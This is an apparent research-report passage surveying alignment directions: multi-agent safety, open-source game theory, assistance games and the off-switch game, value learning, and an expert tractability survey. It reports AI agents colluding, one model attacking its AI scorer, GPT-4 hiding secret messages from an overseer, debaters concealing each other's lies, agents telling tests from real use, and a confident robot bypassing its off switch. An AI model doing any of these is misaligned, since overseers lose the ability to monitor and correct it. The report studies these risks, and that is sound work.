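ARC began with Christiano's theoretical research in 2021 and later added an evaluations team under Beth Barnes. That team became METR, a separate organization, in 2023. By 2025, according to McAleese, METR had 31 full-time equivalent staff and ARC's theory group had 4.

Both groups came from the same organization and shared much of its reputation and many of its contacts, which evidently were not enough to make a theory group grow. The numbers don't show what held it back. METR had AI companies and governments as an audience, each new model gave it more to test, and it could hire engineers who had never worked on alignment theory. ARC needed people who could do original mathematics on a problem without an established method. It paused hiring in January 2024, which could reflect a lack of money, suitable candidates or time to train them. Christiano also left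 that year for the US government's AI Safety Institute. It is also possible that a theory group works best when it is small.

The split also affects the count of new organizations. METR counts as new because the evaluators left and took a new name. If the theorists had left instead, the count would show one more new organization for ELK and one fewer for evaluations, even with the same people doing the same work.

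Most of the experiments took place at existing institutions. Burns and colleagues worked mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, and Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Mallen and a coauthor worked at EleutherAI, a research group founded in 2020 that described its project in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The study of secret-keeping models began in a training program for new researchers, with advisers from Anthropic. Probes take little compute to train and many suitable models are freely available, so a few people could do this work without founding an organization. Cadenza Labs, founded in 2023, was an exception, but it had only three full-time equivalent staff in 2025.

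ARC began to expand again in 2026. Christiano returned as executive director, with Jacob Hilton as vice president of research, and expected ARC to grow rapidly over the following months. ARC advertised for a chief of staff to manage everything except the direction of research, and for someone to automate as much of its technical work as possible. Both jobs would let Christiano lead a larger organization without giving up theoretical research.

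## Multi-agent safety

Multi-agent safety research is based on the claim that individually safe AI systems can still cause harm together. Most research on debate and latent knowledge is instead aimed at making a single system trustworthy.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one version of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian rules. Either rule works if everyone follows it. When the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

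Multi-agent safety overlaps with the use of several models to complete one task, but they are different subjects. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system in which one agent drafts a document, another checks it against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. Over 474 tasks, the checker classified 52% of drafts as containing fabrications. The extra agents are there to catch mistakes that the drafting agent would also make on its own. Hammond and colleagues study harm that comes from the interaction between agents, often ones that work for different people, and exclude any risk that could arise in much the same way with a single system.

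### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three types of failure:

- *Miscoordination:* the agents have the same goal but choose incompatible ways to reach it, like the two drivers. Better communication usually solves this, so it should become rarer as AI improves, except where agents have no time to talk.
- *Conflict:* the agents' goals differ but overlap, and they miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Wars and overfishing are examples. In a test called GovSim, 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution limits. Even the best models avoided a collapse only 54% of the time.
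- *Collusion:* the agents cooperate when people need them to compete or to check each other. After German gas stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017, profit margins at those that adopted them rose by 9% in markets with competition, and by 28% in markets with only two stations.

More capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse, because they are better at pursuing their own goals and at finding ways to cooperate unnoticed. Seven risk factors can contribute to these failures:

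| Risk factor | How it can cause harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another can't verify | A seller can't prove that a used car is sound, so nobody buys it |
| Network effects | Errors and attacks spread between connected agents | A false claim passes from one agent to the next |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favors agents that exploit others | Selfish agents earn more, so users switch to them |
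| Destabilizing dynamics | Agents keep reacting to each other's reactions | In 2011, two pricing bots on Amazon drove a biology textbook to $24 million |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make threats they can't withdraw | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Separate chemistry tools together design a dangerous compound |
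| Multi-agent security | Agents attack or manipulate other agents | A model writing movie reviews tries to hijack the model that scores them |

Hammond and colleagues tested the last example. They trained a small model on 120 invented documents that mentioned such attacks, then asked it to write reviews that would get the highest possible score. The model attacked the scorer in 4% of cases when told the scorer was an AI, and never when told it was a person. The evidence for emergent agency is much weaker. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of it speculative, and it is the only factor for which they have no case study.

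### Two faithful assistants

One example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Suppose Ana and Ben each have an assistant that could do this. The numbers below show how good the evening is for each user. They are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory.

| | Ben's assistant books one table | Ben's assistant books everywhere |
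|---|---|---|
| **Ana's assistant books one table** | Ana 2, Ben 2 | Ana 0, Ben 3 |
| **Ana's assistant books everywhere** | Ana 3, Ben 0 | Ana 1, Ben 1 |

Ana does better when her assistant books everywhere, whether Ben's assistant books one table (she gets 3 instead of 2) or books everywhere (1 instead of 0). The same is true for Ben, so both assistants book everywhere and each user gets 1. Each would have gotten 2 if both assistants had booked one table.

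Neither assistant disobeyed or misunderstood its user, so making them more faithful wouldn't help. An assistant that also gave weight to the other user might book one table, but it would then be serving more than its own user's interests. (Ana might want that, of course, if she cares about other diners.)

Changing the rules can solve the problem without changing the assistants. Suppose both users sign a contract under which a user whose assistant books everywhere gives the other user 2 points. If Ben's assistant books one table, Ana gets 3 − 2 = 1 from booking everywhere and 2 from booking one table. If Ben's assistant books everywhere, she gets 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 from doing the same and 0 + 2 = 2 from booking one table. Booking one table is now better for her in both cases. But someone has to detect when an assistant books everywhere and transfer the points.

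### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents have another option, which is to read each other's code before deciding what to do. Open-source game theory studies this situation. In the prisoner's dilemma, players "cooperate" (here, book one table) or "defect" (book everywhere).

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players use it, both get a payoff of 2. A player who switches to any other program faces an opponent that defects, and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this cooperation is fragile. Adding a comment to one copy doesn't change how it works, but the other copy will defect against it.

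*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a more robust program called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

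When DUPOC plays against itself, both programs cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough. This outcome is harder to predict because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, about 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

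The reason is Löb's theorem, which was an obstacle for self-improving agents but helps here. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so P is true. The proof system can establish this from the code, so it proves "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, it also proves P. Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem that accounts for the limit on proof length.

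The same argument shows that two copies of a program that sounds friendlier, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), will defect against each other. If P is "both programs defect", Löb's theorem gives a proof of P. Both programs find this proof and therefore defect.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, but they couldn't prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves the conjecture for a specific proof system in which swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The swap also turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two must take opposite actions against each other. DUPOC can't be the one that cooperates, because CUPOD would then exploit it. AI agents wrote most of the computer-checked version of the theory,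 which is about 159,000 lines long.

Current AI agents don't work this way, and their developers rarely let competitors inspect them. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also studied agents that have only partial information about each other. They proved that if both players can change what they do without the other noticing, the information doesn't affect which pure outcomes are stable. For example, testing an agent in advance gives others little reason to trust it if it can tell a test from a real interaction. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation.

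That is good for Ana and Ben but could be bad for oversight. In debate, two debaters that can predict each other may find it easier to keep quiet about each other's lies. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers of oversight methods like debate should control how much the agents know about one another.

### Groups of language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules like the contract above work on language models. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, played the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games with instructions to maximize their own points. Every combination of models played each game three times under each rule, except that the reputation games mixed all the models. In total, the models made more than 50,000 decisions.

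Under repetition, the same players met again and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners but could see each new partner's record. Mediation let them have a mediator with a published plan choose for them. Contracts let them agree on payments that depended on what each player did. The models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts themselves.

In the next table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced the others.

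| Rule | Average payoff | After higher-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, each of these rules can sustain full cooperation among self-interested players, but the players may not reach it. Competition between models made outcomes worse without a rule and much better with one. This fits *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), in which large groups without such rules became mostly selfish in all three games as agents copied successful strategies. Contracts would probably work less well in real life, because the experiment enforced every contract automatically.

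It is less clear what these games reveal about a model's general tendencies. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), most models contributed roughly their fair share toward preventing a collective loss, even when there was no risk of one. The prompt stated a group target and a number of rounds, which may have suggested an equal split. More capable models aren't reliably more cooperative. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) put ten copies of a model in a group where helping had no downside. Groups of o3-mini achieved 50% of the best possible result, while groups of the stronger o3 achieved only 17%.

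Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, studied agents that were meant to work together. They gave 12 business tasks to Claude Opus 4.1, working either alone or as a team of agents with different roles. Ten were consulting jobs, such as increasing a bank's profits from loans, modeled on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. The teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agent's.

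Refusals explain only about a fifth of the difference as measured by an AI grader. In the transcripts, managers split the work into narrow tasks, and agents with a narrow task rarely considered ethics. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

The effect varies by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the difference almost disappeared in the consulting tasks (from 0.48 to 0.05) and in a hospital task, but a team building a news recommendation system was still worse than a single agent by the same margin. The GPT models showed no consistent difference. Better training of individual models may therefore solve much of this problem, though not reliably. A follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), found that agents kept to their assigned tasks even when they saw harm they would have prevented if working alone. Its results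 suggest telling agents about the whole system's safety goals and giving them authority to act on those goals.

### Are ordinary rules enough?

Societies already use contracts, competition law, reputation and computer security to deal with self-interested people and companies. If these also work for AI agents, there may be little need for a separate research direction. *CoopEval* gives this objection some support, since familiar rules greatly increased cooperation among models that had been told to be selfish.

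Hammond and colleagues reply that the existing rules have gaps. Laws against collusion may not cover algorithms that learn to keep prices high without communicating or intending to collude. Reputation depends on knowing who the other party is, but people can easily copy or delete software agents, so agents may need permanent IDs. Monitoring messages may not be enough, because models can hide information in ordinary text. In one experiment, GPT-4 got secret messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. Testing models separately can also miss a cyberattack that several of them carry out in harmless-looking steps.

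Companies also have too little reason to close these gaps themselves, since each would pay the full cost of making its agents safer to deal with while others got much of the benefit. But it doesn't follow that alignment researchers should do the work. Regulators and security firms may be better placed to deal with price-fixing or agent IDs. Collusion between an AI system and the AI that oversees it is different, because it directly undermines alignment methods and no market regulator is responsible for it.

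### A foundation and a university base

Multi-agent safety had a dedicated funder before 2023. The Cooperative AI Foundation started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation supports researchers at other institutions. Its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, has 44 authors from 30 institutions, 18 of them universities. Only three of the authors list the foundation as an affiliation.

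Researchers at Vincent Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University have received money from both the foundation and Macroscopic. In 2026 they published *CoopEval* with colleagues in Toronto, Zurich and elsewhere. Some of the *CoopEval* team and most of Duclaux's coauthors also belong to EuroSafeAI, a Zurich group that McAleese did not list under multi-agent safety in 2025.

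Two researchers from ACS, the Prague group, also contributed to the foundation's report: Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak, both at Charles University.

Softmax, the only new organization in this direction, came from outside academia. Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming company Twitch and was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, founded it with two others. It studies what Shear calls "organic alignment", in which agents learn to act as parts of a larger whole, much as cells do in a body. A commenter's list of alignment groups still included Softmax in June 2026.

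AI companies have also begun to publish on the subject. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on multi-agent safety up to mid-2024, but the study of AI teams has eight authors, five of whom work at Anthropic.

Macroscopic remains an important funder. Cooperation between advanced AI systems is one of its three AI safety priorities, along with AI welfare and preventing misuse. It gave about $30 million in 2025 and planned to give $100 million in 2026, but only part of this goes to multi-agent work. Hammond and colleagues also cite funding programs at ARIA and the US National Science Foundation as examples of how public bodies could help.

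Multi-agent safety gained only one small organization, probably because many of the people who could have founded one already had university jobs, and the foundation's grants let them do the research there. A lack of interest doesn't explain it, since experts rate the area highly, and neither does the absence of a funder.

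## The theory of value learning

Training chatbots on human ratings is a simple form of value learning. Theorists study when people's actions, choices or statements are enough to determine what they want, and what a machine has to assume about people to infer it. As in multi-agent safety, most of the research takes place in universities.

### Inferring a reward from behavior

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the machine learns behavior that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalized in 2000, tries to infer the reward function behind someone's behavior.

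Inferring people's values from their choices requires a model of how they choose. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists the three most common. One assumes that people always choose the best option, and another that they balance reward against keeping their behavior varied. In the third, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the option's value and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. With β = 1, someone who values coffee at 1 and tea at 0 chooses coffee about 73% of the time. A machine that assumes β = 1 and observes that rate can infer that the person values coffee 1 more than tea.

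Inferring the right reward matters a great deal if a machine will pursue the inferred reward on someone's behalf, but not much if the goal is only to imitate a skill.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two flaws in giving a robot the reward function that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers from a person's behavior. A robot that adopts a coffee drinker's reward function will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize the person's reward instead. The harder problem is that IRL assumes people act as if they were alone, so it doesn't allow for a person teaching the robot.

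Their alternative, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a person and a robot, who receive the same reward. Only the person knows what the reward depends on. The game consists of:

- a set of world states, S
- a set of actions for each player, Aᴴ for the person and Aᴿ for the robot
- a transition rule, T, which gives the probability of each next state
- a set of possible preferences, Θ, of which only the person knows the true one, θ
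- a reward function, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)
- a starting distribution, P₀, over states and preferences, which both players know
- a discount factor, γ, which reduces the weight of later rewards

A solution is a pair of strategies that together earn the highest expected reward. In the main example, a robot watches a person make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and at first the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

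If θ is 0.49, a person acting alone makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes only that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. The person needs no separate instruction to teach, and the robot needs none to learn, because both behaviors follow from the shared reward.

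### The off-switch result

The same framework gives a robot a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides. The robot's objective is to maximize the person's utility, but the robot is uncertain whether the action would help or harm. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both help and harm.

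In the next table, the action is worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and switching off is worth 0. In the last column, the person is wrong 10% of the time, whatever the stakes.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Ask someone who is always right | Ask someone who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

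With the fallible person, the robot does better to bypass the off switch once it is more than 90% sure that the action is good. Sometimes people would want that, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But by the same reasoning, a robot that is confident and wrong would also bypass the switch. The robot's incentive to defer to the person also shrinks as it learns more about what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that, with a person of limited rationality, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

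The result also assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking and that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) dropped the second assumption. In the paper's example, an assistant has code to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

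| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should approve only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. The best strategy therefore sometimes has the assistant act without asking, even though both players are rational and want the same thing.

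Giving the person more information doesn't reliably fix this. Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, but that a smaller improvement in the person's information can make the assistant defer less. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines the related danger that an assistant may have a reason to tamper with what the person sees.

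### The same behavior with opposite goals

These models all assume something about how well people choose. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a machine could learn this along with people's preferences. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which contains the person's skills and biases and turns R into behavior π. The machine sees only π and has to find a p and an R for which p(R) = π.

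Someone who loses a game of chess could be a weak player who wants to win or a strong player who wants to lose. In general, every planner p has an opposite, −p, which responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative. In symbols, (−p)(R) = p(−R), and so:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A competent planner behaves identically in every situation to a planner that has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst action for achieving it. More observation can't show which kind of planner a person is, because the argument already assumes complete knowledge of what the person would do in every situation. Older ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are milder. For example, doubling every reward changes no decision, and observing someone in more environments can resolve some other ambiguities.

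Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation. Reversing the sign of both p and R takes only a few extra instructions, and so does reversing them back, so neither version is reliably simpler. Two useless explanations are also very short:

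- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward.
- The person is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π specifies, and 0 for anything else.

Both need little more than a description of π, which every explanation has to include in some form. A realistic explanation would need much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect on wine is weaker. A machine that favored simple explanations would therefore probably choose a useless one. This last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. They prove the result about opposite goals for any programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short.

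Yet people interpret one another fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. One such assumption might be that someone who swears after losing at chess probably wanted to win. A machine would need such assumptions too, and Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a small set would be enough.

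### Slightly wrong models of people

Supplying a model of human choice avoids this ambiguity, but the model will always be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how much harm a small mistake can do in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all possible strategies in the same order. For the standard models of choice, even a tiny error about how much people discount the future, or about how actions affect the world, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5, at which the two reward functions are nearly unrelated.

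For example, a reward function might include a reward of 90 points for entering a room and a penalty of 100 points for leaving it one step later. For someone who values reward at the next step at 90% of reward now, these cancel and don't affect behavior, so a machine that assumes this rate can't infer from behavior whether they belong in the reward function. If the true rate is 91%, visiting the room lowers the total reward by 1 point. If the reward and penalty were both a million times larger, the visit would lower the total by a million points, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about.

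Some errors matter less. A machine can be completely wrong about β in the Boltzmann model and still rank strategies correctly. The theorems also describe the worst case, which might be avoided by ruling out strange reward functions like the one above. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments in which wrong models of people caused large errors, but better models reduced them. This is some reason to keep improving the models, but it guarantees nothing about a machine that will optimize the inferred reward much harder than any person could.

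### Building an assistant

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a person and a robot cook together in a game with only a handful of recipes. The person sometimes waits instead of picking up an ingredient. The robot can then rule out soup, because someone who wanted soup would have picked up the tomatoes.

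*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which a person builds a house in the video game Minecraft and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct change to a block earns both players 1 point, and each incorrect change loses them 1 point. A standard reinforcement learning method failed. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing.

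AssistanceZero separates predicting a person's goal from choosing how to help. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search algorithm like the one used to master Go then compares possible actions using those predictions. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a simulated person, which combined a planning algorithm with a model trained to imitate five people from only 18 recorded building sessions.

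| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | none |
| Trained to imitate an expert human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after a player removed one or two misplaced ones. These results are good evidence that assistance games no longer have to be tiny. But the experiment didn't include an assistant trained on human ratings or test whether AssistanceZero would accept being switched off.

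Laidlaw and colleagues suggest doing the same with chatbots. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would have to discover the task, and another model would judge the result. Prompting a language model to play a user with a given intent is already the usual way to simulate users for training, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). But someone still has to write down the intents, so this teaches an assistant to discover goals that its developers could already describe.

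*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with a performance guarantee for repeated assistance games. Over time, the human and the assistant earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. However, the assistant sees its reward after every round, so these methods don't have to solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

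Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which the way a robot interprets a person's actions determines whether the person can correct it. The person wants help building shape A, but the robot starts out 70% sure that the goal is shape B. Putting the next block on the side is the only good move for A, while the side and the top are equally good for B. If the person chooses the side, a robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning raises its probability for A from 30% to only 46%, and builds B. Choosing the top would make B even more likely, so neither move corrects the robot. A robot that expects people to choose informative moves infers from the side placement that the person wants A, because someone who wanted B would have used the top. This kind of correction works in one step only when every goal has a move that can identify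 it.

### Ratings and written rules

While theorists worked on these problems, companies found a practical substitute in training models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method from simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 to summaries in 2020 and general chatbots in 2022. Most companies now rely heavily on it, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). Several also write down how a model should behave, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec.

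There is a good case that this made the theory less urgent. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that to infer what people want, a machine needs assumptions it can't get from behavior alone, and written rules supply some of them directly. Language models also learn from enormous amounts of text in which people explain their own and others' mistakes, so few chatbots would conclude that someone who lost at chess had wanted to lose. Writing is behavior too, so in principle the same ambiguity applies, but assuming that people usually mean what they say resolves most everyday cases.

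The opposing view is that ratings measure what people approve of, which can differ from what they want. Garber and colleagues cite a proof that when raters see only part of what a model did, training can favor work that looks good but has hidden flaws. Laidlaw and colleagues add that rating one reply at a time discourages a model from asking what the user meant. Written rules can be too vague to determine what a user wants. If a user cancels a gym reminder every evening but complains every month about being unfit, a rule to "help users achieve their goals" doesn't settle whether the cancellations or the complaints are the mistake.

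For ordinary requests, the first view seems right, because people broadly agree on how to interpret one another and can usually see when a chatbot has misunderstood. The second view is more convincing for systems that act for long periods without supervision, or in situations where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. But the theory doesn't yet solve those cases either, because someone has to supply the assistance game with a list of possible preferences and a model of the person.

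### A center, a company and an institute

Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, the same year that Berkeley researchers introduced assistance games. The center has kept working on them. Everyone who wrote the 2024 off-switch paper was affiliated with CHAI, and two of them, Russell and Bedaywi, also worked on the 2026 learning guarantees. Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation helped fund AssistanceZero.

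Researchers who left Berkeley often joined or started groups elsewhere. Dylan Hadfield-Menell now leads a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. McAleese lists the group under language model safety, with 10 FTEs. Fernández Fisac moved to Princeton and continued to work on assistance games. Anca Dragan went to Google DeepMind to lead AI safety work. Adam Gleave, a former CHAI student, co-founded the nonprofit FAR.AI in 2022, but it works on AI safety more broadly.

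Stuart Armstrong tried to turn the theory into a business. He and Rebecca Gorman founded Aligned AI in Oxford in 2022, a year before the period this report covers. The company worked on "concept extrapolation", extending a goal learned from limited examples to unfamiliar situations. By 2025 its founders were also publishing on the more immediate problem of screening out prompts that trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. McAleese counted two FTEs at the company that year.

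Joe Edelman and colleagues founded the Meaning Alignment Institute, the direction's one new organization, in 2023. With money from OpenAI, it used a chatbot to ask about 500 Americans what mattered to them in difficult situations, and then asked them which of the resulting values were wiser. It has since extended its work to institutions such as markets and governments. The institute largely avoids the problem of inferring values from behavior by asking people about them directly. No new organization in McAleese's list therefore took up that problem as its main work.

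## The explanation from low tractability

The simplest explanation for the gaps is that new organizations in these directions would have achieved too little to be worth founding. The argument has three premises:

1. A new group was unlikely to make useful progress with the money available between 2023 and 2025.
2. Funders and potential founders judged this correctly.
3. They stayed away for that reason.

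Whether a problem was hopeless is a separate question from whether that belief kept new organizations from forming. If funders wrongly thought a problem was hopeless, the shortage of organizations resulted from a mistake that better arguments could have corrected. If the problem was hopeless but founders stayed away for another reason, such as the lack of a salary, tractability made no difference.

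### What 53 experts expected

The best evidence on whether progress was likely comes from O'Brien and colleagues. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research, and 53 did so. Respondents picked the categories they knew best. For each area in them, they gave a score from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) to two statements:

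- *Importance:* solving the area's core problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk that AI kills more than 100 people or does more than $10 billion of damage.
- *Tractability:* about $10 million of extra money over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76 by multiplying their average scores for importance and tractability. Predicting which new capabilities will appear as models grow came first (5.00 and 4.25). Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks came second (4.67 and 4.33), and evaluations of deception and similar behavior came third (4.75 and 4.25). Six of the top ten areas are about testing for dangerous capabilities. This fits the explanation well, since the new organizations also grew largest in evaluations.

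The next table gives the scores for the areas closest to the five neglected directions, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Direction | Area in the survey | Importance | Tractability | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 (10) | 53 |
| | Embedded agency | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 59 |
| Scalable oversight | Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 32 |
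| | Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 47 |
| | Recursive reward modeling | 3.22 (9) | 3.13 (8) | 63 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 39 |
| Multi-agent safety | Metrics and evaluations | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 7 |
| | Security | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 8 |
| | Safety and emergent functionality | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 11 |
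| | Transparency and communication | 4.00 (5) | 4.25 (4) | 16 |
| | Collusion and collective behavior | 4.43 (7) | 3.80 (5) | 17 |
| | Network effects | 4.33 (6) | 3.83 (6) | 18 |
| Value learning (nearest areas) | Better elicitation of human preferences | 3.60 (10) | 3.67 (9) | 43 |
| | Human-AI interaction and collaboration | 3.20 (5) | 3.50 (4) | 57 |

The survey report lists the tractability of multi-agent security as 4.14 in its text and 4.00 in its tables. The 4.00 is probably right, because six whole-number ratings can't average 4.14. In iterated distillation and amplification, people repeatedly use weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones. In recursive reward modeling, they split a task into parts that are easier to score.

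The low-tractability explanation fits eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) best. Raters thought ELK slightly more important than debate but scored it a full point lower on tractability than on importance. The explanation fits multi-agent safety worst, because all six of its areas are in the top 18 and their tractability scores are close to those of the evaluation areas. Multi-agent security is also one of the five areas on which raters agreed most. The six results aren't independent, though, because at most seven people rated each area, probably the same people each time.

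The theoretical side of multi-agent research did less well. A separate area, mechanism design and multi-agent communication, covers how to set rules that give agents a reason to cooperate. It scored only 2.80 for importance, from five raters, but 3.50 for tractability. If these raters were typical, experts doubted its importance more than its tractability.

The survey's scores for value learning are weak evidence of its tractability, because no area in the survey was about inferring what people want from their behavior. Better elicitation is closer to the Meaning Alignment Institute's approach of asking people directly what they want.

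Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. If two of the eight people who rated ELK had each given it one more point for tractability, it would have tied with debate. Every area in the table averages above 3, the score for "neutral". Even on embedded agency, the raters as a group were unsure that the money would produce progress, rather than expecting it to fail.

The problems the raters scored were also broader than the ones theorists work on. O'Brien and colleagues described ELK as finding methods to reveal knowledge hidden inside models, a description that would include a probe that works most of the time. ARC's worst-case version would probably have scored lower. Their description of debate covers experiments as well as theorems.

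### Two years and $10 million

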